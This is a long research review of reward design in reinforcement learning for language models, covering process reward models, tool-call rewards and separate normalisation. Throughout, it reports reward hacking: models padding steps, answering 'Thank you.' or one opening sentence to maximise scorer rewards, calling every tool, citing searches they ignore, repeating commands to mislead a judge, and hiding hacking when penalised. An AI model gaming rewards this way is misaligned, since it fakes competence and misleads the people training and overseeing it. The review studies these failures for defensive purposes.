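|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
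| Second | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Third (the mistake) | 0.2 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| First filler step | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Last filler step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the sum, the mistake gets more credit than any filler step, because every later score counts in its favour.

PURE's software approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores and adding them up as usual:

reward for a step = score × exp(−score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(−score ÷ T) over all steps

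The lower a step's score, the more weight it gets, and as T approaches zero only the worst step counts. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, so padding can still raise the total a little. In the example, ten filler steps raise it from 0.20 to 0.22, and a hundred would raise it to 0.32.

In their experiments, training on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25. One typical exploit was to plan without solving the problem. The PRM gave high scores to introductory "thinking" steps and low scores to wrong calculations, so training made planning more likely and calculations less likely. Training on the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps.

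The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, the model trained on step scores for about 8,000 problems and also received an outcome reward on a tenth of them.

| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward | PURE, step scores only | PURE with some outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
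| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best on all three models, but its five-point lead over the outcome reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile because it comes almost entirely from solving nine more problems on AMC23, a 40-problem test. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averages 46.0% and the outcome reward 45.3%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, because the combination matched or beat the outcome reward on every benchmark. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, so the results for training on step scores alone leave out what happened after that checkpoint.

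### One giant step, then none

The Qwen2.5-Math run that used only step scores began to fail at step 270. The PRM's reward rose while accuracy dropped sharply, and the model answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores text from left to right, without information about whether more will follow, so it scores a pleasantry as a harmless beginning. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone, and they consider it unavoidable with PRMs of this design.

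A different version of their method led the model to write its whole solution as one enormous step. When calculating advantages, they had subtracted an average step score once for every step, so a response with many steps lost more than one with few, even if both had the same total reward. Writing a single step avoided this loss but left the PRM with only one thing to score. Calculating the average over tokens removed the incentive.

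Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented the empty replies, and training stayed about as stable as with outcome rewards alone. But the balance between the two rewards matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. The long, repetitive responses had all been wrong until step 360. At step 361, the verifier, which checked only the final answer, began to accept some of them, and accuracy crashed within five updates.

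Cheng and colleagues blame those accepted responses for the collapse. The timing fits, but giving such responses a reward of 0 didn't help much. They attribute this to the model then finding kinds of repetition that their detector missed. An outcome reward can stop a model from skipping the problem, but not from surrounding a right answer with text that the PRM scores highly.

### High scores, hardly any right answers

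In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using one of two PRMs as the only reward. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM is designed to detect the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

With Skywork's PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 in the training curves (above 0.9 according to the abstract), but the model was writing elaborate, wrong solutions, and accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every response had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its minimum step score is perfect.

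To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from AIME 2025, the average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472. Style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that this part can hardly reflect sound reasoning. Scoring a trace also affects what a model reveals in it. When Baker and colleagues penalised models for revealing reward hacking, the models learned to hide it.

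When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores of a larger Skywork PRM changed by only −0.02 on average. This simpler test alone would not have revealed the sensitivity to style that appeared in optimised text.

Qwen's PRM also looked robust in another test, in which researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise a PRM's score when added to a wrong solution. On problems not used in the search, the best string raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but lowered Qwen's from 0.287 to 0.245. Using the minimum step score resisted added text, as the arithmetic predicts, yet the same PRM failed completely once a model could choose to write almost nothing. A possible reason is that Qwen's PRM mostly checked whether the steps looked right, and not whether they addressed the question. Removing the question from the input lowered its average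 score by only 0.07.

This was an unusually harsh test because the policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance to earn reward by reasoning better. An outcome reward would have scored both strategies as failures, but it might not have changed the result much. At a success rate of 3%, 78% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and in those groups the step scores alone would still determine which rollouts the optimiser favours.

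### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate*, whose gate Gan and colleagues adopted, uses step scores only in those groups. Each step's credit is its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps. The trainer then normalises these credits over all the steps in the group.

Inside the gate, the rule is still a sum. In a group of two failed rollouts, the three-step solution above and its padded version, the same mistake gets an advantage of −1.44 in the short version and +1.14 in the padded one, because ten filler steps follow it there.

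The paper proves that the advantages don't change if every step's credit in a group shifts or scales by the same amount, so a trick that raises all the credit equally gains nothing. The proof doesn't rule out gains from padding, which raises the credit in one rollout relative to the others.

In the experiments, the gate mattered more than the credit rule. The table averages the published results on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

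| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, gated | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Adding the gate to a simple product of step scores raised accuracy by 16.7 points, and VeriGate's own credit rule added another 1.1. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements. In percentage points, VeriGate beat the outcome reward by 3.0 with this model and by 1.6 with a seven-billion-parameter model.

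The paper also checks for hacking by scoring the responses with a second PRM that was not used in training. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from the second one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its gains carried over better. However, both models' accuracy was below 2%, so neither had learned to solve those problems.

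VeriGate's gate has not been tested in a long run with long traces. The smaller model trained for 900 steps with at most 8 problems per step, and the larger one for 800 steps with at most 16, so the runs covered at most 7,200 and 12,800 problems, counting repeats. Cheng and colleagues used 64 problems per step, and their PRM-only run began to fail after about 17,000 problems. The smaller VeriGate model was also limited to 512 tokens per response, which left little room for padding.

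### Scores tied to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, redesigned the scorer itself. Their conditional reward model (CRM) estimates, for each step, the probability h that the solution goes irreparably wrong there, given that it was still sound before. The reward for the step is:

step reward = log(1 − h)

The probability that the whole solution is right is the product of the (1 − h) terms, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of that probability. No step's reward can exceed 0, so filler cannot raise the total. If h is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the three steps in the example, the solution has a 16% chance of being right and its total reward is −1.82. Adding ten filler steps, each with an h of 0.2, would lower the total reward to −4.05.

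This removes the reward for padding but not the reward for saying little, since a single sentence with h at 0.05 would get −0.05. Protection against empty replies has to come from the scorer's training. CRM learns from labels for whether the final answer was right and where the first fatal mistake occurred, so it should learn to give a low total to any reply that ends without an answer. But it too scores only the text so far, so it may rate an opening sentence highly if most training solutions with similar openings succeeded.

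Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. These are averages of their results on six benchmarks:

| Step scores | Without outcome reward | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

CRM alone beat the outcome reward by almost five points. Much of that lead comes from the two small AIME tests, and on the other four benchmarks it is only 2.3 points. CRM scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 alone and 33.3% when combined with the outcome reward, a difference of only three problems. Still, a reward with no access to the right answers did at least as well as one that checked them, which is notable if it holds.

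The ordinary PRM failed in the familiar way, with its reward rising quickly while the model filled its responses with repeated text and became less accurate. With CRM, accuracy kept improving in the training curves. This shows that CRM lasts longer than the ordinary PRM, but PURE's minimum also looked stable for 200 steps before it failed. To establish that CRM needs no outcome reward, a run would have to continue well beyond the point where accuracy stops rising.

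CRM also assumes that a fatal mistake can't be undone. Its estimate of the chance that a solution is still sound can fall from one step to the next but never rise, so it can't reward a model for fixing an error. Unless the scorer learns to treat repairable errors as harmless, the reward will discourage a model from continuing after a mistake it could have corrected.

### Testing a scorer before training on it

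Developers could test a PRM for weaknesses before using it as a reward. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave the answer and its correctness unchanged, and measured how five PRMs' scores changed. Adding redundant steps raised the score from Qwen's PRM by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Math-Shepherd's PRM was more sensitive to the order of the steps, and reordering them raised its score by more than 10% in 32.8% of cases.

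For a PRM that averages its step scores, they derive exactly when padding pays:

change in the mean = added steps ÷ all steps × (average score of the added steps − original average)

In the running example, the gain is 10 ÷ 13 × (0.8 − 0.67) = 0.10. Padding raises the score whenever the filler scores higher than the average existing step, so bad solutions' scores are the easiest to raise.

In a later study, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (published in August 2026), Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and searched for added text that would still raise the score from Qwen's PRM. The table gives the number of successful edits and the size of the effect.

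| Problems | Mean of the step scores | Minimum of the step scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 edits, largest gain 0.294 | 1 edit |
| MATH500 | 41 edits, largest gain 0.232 | 19 edits, largest gain 0.020 |

Nearly all the successful edits on GSM8K added confident-sounding "verification" steps after the wrong answer. In a control experiment, padding with no deceptive content worked just as well, whereas changing numbers or dropping steps without padding never raised the score. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score didn't block every attack, because an edit can rewrite that step instead of adding text after it. On MATH500, this scoring method reduced the size of the gains far more than their number.

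Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned the PRM to give the successful edits lower scores and attacked it again. In the most careful comparison, attacks succeeded on between 3.7% and 7.4% of problems, down from 14.8%. The largest gain from an attack was still about 0.2, down from 0.333. Fine-tuning on examples from random edits worked as well as fine-tuning on examples from their more elaborate search.

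Their search sorts edits into 25 categories by type and size. A developer might report the share of categories tested and repaired, but they warn against reading too much into that figure because one untested category can contain the worst exploit. In a simulation where they knew every exploit's severity, repairing 96% of the categories still left an exploit 62% as bad as the original worst case.

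Neither of these studies trained a model against the PRM, so their results don't directly show what happens under long optimisation. Their edits also start from a complete solution, so they couldn't have produced "Thank you." or the one-sentence reply that exploited the minimum. A developer could easily add empty, irrelevant and unfinished responses to the test set. A harder test is to train a policy against the repaired PRM, with a generous token limit and at least as many problems as the final run will use, and to track the accuracy of its answers without using it as a reward. If accuracy stalls or drops while the PRM's score keeps rising, the PRM isn't ready to be used as a reward without an outcome check.

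## Do rewards for tool calls and searches teach useful tool use?

A model with tools can pause its reasoning to search a database or run a program. It writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In one chemistry example, a model looks up a compound's database number, receives 612298, and uses it in a second call to get the molecular weight. The training update leaves out the returned text because the model didn't write it.

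An outcome reward reinforces every call in a successful rollout, even a useless one. Developers who want to guide tool use more closely have four kinds of reward to choose from:

| Reward | What changes the score | Simplest exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Call reward | A bonus for each call | Making pointless calls |
| Match reward | A bonus for calls that match a reference solution | Trying every tool |
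| Evidence reward | A bonus for finding or citing relevant text | Citing text without relying on it |
| Cost reward | A charge for each call | Guessing without tools |

*LexiHorizon*'s search bonus is a call reward. OTC, a method from 2025 that several later papers use for comparison, is a cost reward.

### Calling everything

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested match rewards on chemistry questions, each with a reference chain of tool calls (3.15 on average). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 100 steps without worked examples and rewarded it for recall, the share of reference calls it made with the right arguments.

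The model learned to call almost every tool. It made 18.33 calls per question, and 49.6% of them went to a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes, it used up its 16 turns without giving an answer.

Adding precision, the share of the model's own calls that match the reference, fixed this. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × matching calls ÷ (calls made + calls in the reference)

Suppose the reference has three calls:

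| Calls made | Matching | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, one of them wrong | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3, all right | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18, including the right three | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The list of 18 calls scores higher than the short list with one mistake on recall, but far lower on F1. An extra call can never lower recall. It raises F1 on average only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, so at an F1 of 0.67, a model should make another call only if that call has more than a 33% chance of belonging in the chain.

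Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards based on F1. The models trained on them made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question, and none ran out of turns. F1 also rewards correcting mistakes. If a model mistypes an argument in one of three calls and then repeats that call correctly, its F1 is 0.86, compared with 0.67 if it leaves the mistake.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes the same weakness in recall and adds a penalty for calls above a budget based on the reference:

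penalty = α × (calls − budget) ÷ budget

When a question needs no tools, the model gets the full reward if it makes no calls and nothing if it makes any. *MATCH* (2026) closes another loophole by giving credit for correct arguments only if the model has chosen the right tool.

### Better calls without better answers

A closer match to the reference doesn't guarantee a better answer. The next table compares models that Dariani and colleagues trained only on worked examples with models they trained further on an F1 reward. It lists tool F1, then the share of 200 answers that a language model judged correct.

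| Model | Examples only | Examples, then match reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.5% / 65.5% | 95.8% / 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% / 69.5% | 95.9% / 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4% / 65.5% | 95.7% / 68.0% |

The match reward didn't depend on the final answer. All three models chose their tools better after training on it, but Llama gave fewer correct answers. The changes in accuracy were 6, 11 and 5 questions, so any of them could be due to chance.

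The study also doesn't compare the match reward with a sound outcome reward. Dariani and colleagues tried adding a term for the answer, but it required the model to copy each returned value exactly. Only 57% of the numbers passed, although 92% were within 1% of the right value.

On all three models, training on worked examples alone gave a higher tool F1 than training with the match reward alone, and answer accuracy was 5.5 to 8.5 points higher. A developer who already has reference chains may therefore benefit more from training on them as examples than from using them to compute a reward.

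Matching also penalises valid alternative routes to the answer, as with Palandye and colleagues' step reward. References can go out of date too. Dariani and colleagues dropped 57 of their 1,623 training questions because the recorded calls no longer gave the recorded results.

### Searching too much or too little

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model can check claims by searching Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 for choosing the right search tools, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

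They compared this gated reward with two alternatives. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. When they rewarded the choice of tool even after a wrong verdict, the judge searched excessively in both training and tests.

A judge that guesses between two answers is right about half the time. If its early searches didn't make it more accurate, the outcome reward didn't encourage it to keep searching. Without the gate, a judge that made the right search but reached the wrong verdict could still earn 0.5, as much as a guess earns on average.

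This is the most direct evidence here that a call reward can help and that it needs a gate. However, Hu and colleagues show the two failures mainly through training curves and report no search counts. Inside the gate, the size of the bonus mattered little. Average accuracy was 89.6% with one weight and 86.9% with the other, not a statistically significant difference.

The result may also depend on the task. Hu and colleagues generated each question from a document, so a search was nearly always useful. On a mixture of tasks, the same bonus would give a correct answer with a search a higher reward than an equally correct answer without one. *ToolCUA* (2026) tries to avoid this by labelling each task according to whether tools help. But the right label depends on the model, since a small model may need a search to answer a question that a large one can answer without it.

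### Calls that the model ignores

A model can make the right search and then ignore the result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking" in *Proof-of-Use*. They studied DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for format and a correct answer. It received no bonus for tool calls, but an outcome reward doesn't discourage a useless search if the model gets the answer right anyway.

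To expose the problem, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. Ma and colleagues say this behaviour was consistent across questions, but print only one example and give no rate.

They also cite an agent, trained in the same way with more tools, that used web search for 94.6% of its calls and almost never opened a page. This narrow tool use doesn't prove that the agent ignored what it found, because the search results may have contained enough to answer the question.

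Their remedy combines three evidence rewards. After each search, the model must state whether the results helped and cite the ones it will use.

- The citation reward is +1 if the statement is consistent and the cited items exist, and −1 otherwise.
- The sensitivity reward tests the statement. If the model said that the results helped, the software swaps the cited text for something unrelated and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. If the model said "no", the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far that probability rises.
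- The answer reward starts as a score for whether the cited text supports the answer and shifts towards correctness as accuracy improves.

Without the sensitivity reward, a model could earn every citation point by always saying that the results didn't help. But this reward tests only what the model says about the evidence, so a model could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory.

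The total reward is the average of the three rewards, and a wrong answer can still earn the other two. Suppose a model gives valid citations but a wrong answer, and swapping the text lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.2. Once the answer reward depends only on correctness, the model earns (1 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.57. A correct answer without any search earns only (0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. The reward therefore favours searching even when the model already knows the answer.

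The agent trained this way averaged 67% on seven sets of questions, as graded by a language model, compared with 60% for the version of DeepResearcher with the same tools. Before reinforcement learning, the agent had also been trained on examples written by GPT-5. Training on those examples alone gave 42%, but Ma and colleagues didn't train a model on the examples and then reward it only for correct answers, so it's unknown how much of the seven-point lead came from the evidence rewards.

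### Repetition that looks like work

Programming agents can also earn rewards for tool calls that do nothing useful. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software, with a reward for passing the tests and a smaller one for completing each stage of the work. A language model judged some of the stages. If a stage required repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times.

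They added a penalty for six kinds of empty action that a program can detect, including running the same command three times in a row, printing fixed text, waiting, and repeating a command when nothing has changed. A step with such an action scores −1 or less. Any other step in a completed stage scores 1.5 if the whole repair succeeds and −0.8 if it fails.

After 30 training steps, the agent trained with the penalties fixed 56.0% of 500 software problems, compared with 49.4% for one trained without them and 44.0% for the original model. The agent trained without the penalties made 18.7% more calls, and it repeated commands 66.8% more often than the original model, while such repetition almost disappeared in the agent trained with them.

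The stage reward needed a guard in this experiment because the stage judge had created an incentive to repeat commands, so the result doesn't show that an outcome reward needs one. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent only on whether the repair succeeded. That agent improved for 15 steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20. Their full method also normalises advantages differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

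### Charges that suppress useful calls

Evidence is mixed on whether OTC, which penalizes each tool call to curb excessive searching, preserves accuracy. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OTC consistently reduced performance, in one case lowering exact-match accuracy by 14.2%. That comparison allowed a small model only one call per problem, so it may not apply to longer searches.

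A penalty for each tool call is most likely to do harm early in training, before the model has learned to search well. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time from memory and 12% of the time with two searches. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, searching earns 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 on average, less than the 0.05 for answering from memory. Training therefore discourages searching, even though practice would have raised its accuracy to 60% and its average reward to 0.50.

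Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, designed a method called EAPO to avoid this. In each group of 16 rollouts, at least two have no access to tools, so the trainer can see whether the model needs them. A correct answer that uses tools earns:

reward = d + (1 − d) × exp(−(calls − fewest calls))

Here d is the share of rollouts that failed, used as a measure of difficulty, and "fewest calls" is the lowest number of calls in any correct rollout. The table gives the reward for a correct answer that used two calls.

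| Correct rollouts | Fewest calls in a correct rollout | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 of 16 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 of 16 | 2 | 1.00 |

The penalty for tool calls is large when the question is easy and the model can answer it without tools. On a hard question, the penalty stays small even if a lucky guess without tools brings the lowest number of calls among correct rollouts to zero. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes that OTC also compares calls with this minimum, and objects that the minimum shifts as the model changes.

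With Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO raised average performance on nine benchmarks by 3.9 points over ordinary GRPO. On the four that involve searching for facts, the average F1 between the model's answers and the reference answers rose from 46.8% to 51.6%, while tool calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on tool calls but kept the rest of their method, calls on one of these benchmarks rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and F1 fell from 54.1% to 51.2%. A penalty that depends on difficulty can therefore reduce searches without reducing accuracy.

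The mathematics results are less encouraging, with an average of 0.99 calls under EAPO and 0.96 under ordinary GRPO. On GSM8K's school arithmetic, the original model solved 90.2% of problems without tools, yet the EAPO model still made about one call per problem to reach 92.0%. It evidently hadn't learned to avoid using the tool on problems it could solve without it. The rollouts without tools used a prompt that forbade them, so the model may have learned to do without tools mainly when told to.

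A model can learn to make fewer tool calls without learning better judgement. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that a model that reasons about images went from about 0.63 tool calls per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 during training, and interprets the drop as learned efficiency. But the video model in *FrameThinker* stopped using its tools because guessing had become the safer way to earn reward.

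*CARE-PO* mentions proposals to reward each tool call to keep models from cutting calls indiscriminately. If the reward and the penalty for calls apply to the same calls, they cancel out. They can help only if they apply under different conditions, such as a reward on questions where tools raise accuracy and a penalty on the rest.

### How far an outcome reward goes

Search-R1, a search agent from 2025, is the usual example of training without a reward for tool calls. Chen and colleagues describe methods of this kind as rewarding the final answer and limiting the number of calls per rollout. They object that a fixed limit can stop the model before it has finished a hard problem.

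Ma and colleagues tested a version of Search-R1 on the same seven sets of questions as their own agent. Search-R1 averaged 54% and their agent 67%, though Search-R1 had a slightly higher F1 on HotpotQA (55.9% against 54.9%). Search-R1 searched only a local collection, while their agent could also search the web and had learned from GPT-5's examples, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward.

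Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training can achieve most of the improvement in search without penalizing calls. When they only prompted Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, it averaged an F1 of 11.2% on the four fact-finding benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 46.8%, and EAPO added 4.8 points. Supervised examples may account for part of the first increase, since EAPO scored much lower on HotpotQA without them.

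To test whether any call reward is needed, a developer could train copies of one model with the same worked examples, tools and limits. One copy would get only an outcome reward. Each of the others would get that reward plus either a call reward, a match reward, an evidence reward or a call penalty. Each version would need runs with several random seeds, all long enough for accuracy to level off.

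The test questions should range from facts the model already knows to facts it can't know without searching. For each question, the developer would measure accuracy with tools disabled and with tool use required. The difference measures how much the tools help that model. A bonus for tool calls is justified if the model trained only on outcomes keeps missing searches that would have helped, and the bonus corrects this. If that model instead keeps searching where tools add nothing, a penalty for calls is justified, provided it stops those searches without reducing accuracy elsewhere.

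To test whether the model uses what it finds, the developer could change a fact in the returned text and check whether the final answer changes with it. Counting calls wouldn't show this. If the model trained only on outcome rewards already passed this test and searched where tools helped, adding an evidence reward would make little difference.

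## Do gating and separate normalisation keep correctness first?

A correctness gate determines which rollouts earn an auxiliary reward, but not how much that reward counts after normalisation. GRPO adds up a rollout's rewards and normalises the total within the group, whereas NVIDIA's Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO, January 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them up.

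### Different totals, identical advantages

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1, such as correctness and format. One rollout earns neither reward, and the other earns one or both.

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 / +0.71 | −0.71 / +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 / +0.71 | −1.41 / +1.41 |

GRPO divides by the spread of the total rewards, so earning both rewards brings no more credit than earning one. GDPO preserves the difference in credit by normalising each reward separately. It then normalises the advantages over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

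GDPO gives more credit for earning both rewards, but that doesn't put correctness first. With equal weights, a rollout that earns only the format point gets +0.71, the same as one that earns only the correctness point.

Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Two of three rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so every total is 1. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would still produce non-zero advantages. But the first reward normalises to 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second to −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so each rollout's two values sum to zero.

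### Tool calls and mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on tool calling for 100 steps with 4,000 examples, and ran each method five times. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of well-formatted responses was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The three-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and its shares of well-formatted responses were within a percentage point of each other.

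They also trained the smaller model using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, and none of the responses had the right format, probably because the format reward was small next to the correctness reward and, without the division, stayed small even in groups that tied on correctness. Wang found the opposite with the household agent, where removing the division prevented the collapse. The division can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the small reward it amplifies teaches the model something useful.

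Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and any response of up to 4,000 tokens earned another, whether or not it was right. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped. Correctness then recovered under both methods. It kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply.

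On AIME 2024, all three models scored higher after training with GDPO than with GRPO, by 29.4% to 23.1%, 53.1% to 50.2% and 56.9% to 54.6%. But all three had scored higher still before training, at 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7%. Separate normalisation therefore reduced the loss of accuracy on these hard problems but did not put correctness first. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently does better is too strong, because across five benchmarks and three models GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and one was a tie.

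### Lowering the weight or adding a condition

Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, the easier reward, for the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 points at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. This supports their argument that training favours the easier reward unless its weight is cut drastically.

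The AIME scores suggest why moderate cuts did so little. With equal weights, GRPO lowered the share of responses over the limit from 85.6% to 2.1%, at a cost of 5.2 points of accuracy. If w is the weight on length, the change in average reward is:

change in reward = 0.835w − 0.052

This is positive for any w above about 0.06. At a weight of 0.25, the reward gained from brevity was still four times the reward lost from lower accuracy. The estimate is rough because the AIME problems weren't the training problems, but it shows how far a developer may have to lower the weight on a reward that is easy to earn.

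Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers, with its weight back at 1. The table shows the results for the same model, and its last column gives the average score on five benchmarks.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
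| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, length reward for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length reward for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The condition kept the model from quickly maximising the length score early in training, and correctness dipped only slightly. It also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses.

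The condition alone didn't raise average accuracy under GRPO, because losses on three other benchmarks offset the gains on AIME. It helped most when combined with GDPO, the only version that beat the untrained model on AIME. This makes conditioning more promising than reweighting, but the evidence comes from one model, with no repeat runs reported.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma's (2026) handbook for practitioners, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, gives a more detailed but smaller-scale example of an easy reward dominating training. The four-billion-parameter agent answered questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. Its reward was the sum of an F1 correctness score and four behavioural terms.

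By step 1,000, held-out accuracy had fallen by 6.9 points, while the score for grounding answers in the retrieved text had reached about 88%. The agent was making about one search per question, which suggests it had learned to search little, although Verma writes that it had learned to search a lot. Searching less is the easiest way to avoid the penalties for excessive calls and repeated queries. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, and responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse returned at step 1,416, which suggests that the reward, rather than the limit, was the cause.

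Verma then put the four behavioural terms behind the smooth correctness gate. The book presents this as the cure for the hacking, but its own tests support a weaker claim. The main version also used Clip-Cov, a method that limits updates to the tokens where the model's choices are narrowing fastest. Verma changed one part at a time:

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Collapsed; stopped at about step 600 |
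| Linear sum without the gate | Survived, but did worse |
| Fixed multiplier in place of the gate | Did worst of the four |
| Gate without Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy swung up and down |

The run with the linear sum didn't collapse in this test, so the gate doesn't explain why some runs collapse and others don't. Verma accepts this and credits the gate only with better optimisation. The F1-only run failed, which is evidence against using correctness alone, but it is a single run, and much larger outcome-only runs succeeded. Tests that removed one behavioural term at a time are incomplete. One ran out of memory, Verma paused another, and a third hadn't started.

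The measurements also seem unreliable. Verma evaluated the main version twice, with 500 questions per benchmark each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book doesn't explain this 7.7-point gap, which is larger than the drop that Verma attributes to reward hacking. Verma still considers the ranking of the versions reliable, because the main version scored highest in both evaluations.

### A trivial term at full strength

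Separate normalisation gives the same spread to every reward that varies within the group. Compared with a plain sum, this gives correctness more influence if the other rewards vary more than it does, and less if they vary less.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) encountered the first situation in *Two is better than one*, when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without a verifier, using two rewards. One measured how many of the seven rollouts agreed on an answer, and the other the model's confidence in its own text. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence term's gradient was 10 to 20 times larger than the agreement term's, and accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 69.4% and dropped to 46.5% by step 280. When they normalised the rewards separately, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280.

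Agreement is only a proxy for correctness. Separate normalisation also didn't keep training stable by itself. Both of those runs also penalised the tokens that were narrowing the model's choices. In a run with separate normalisation but without that penalty, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

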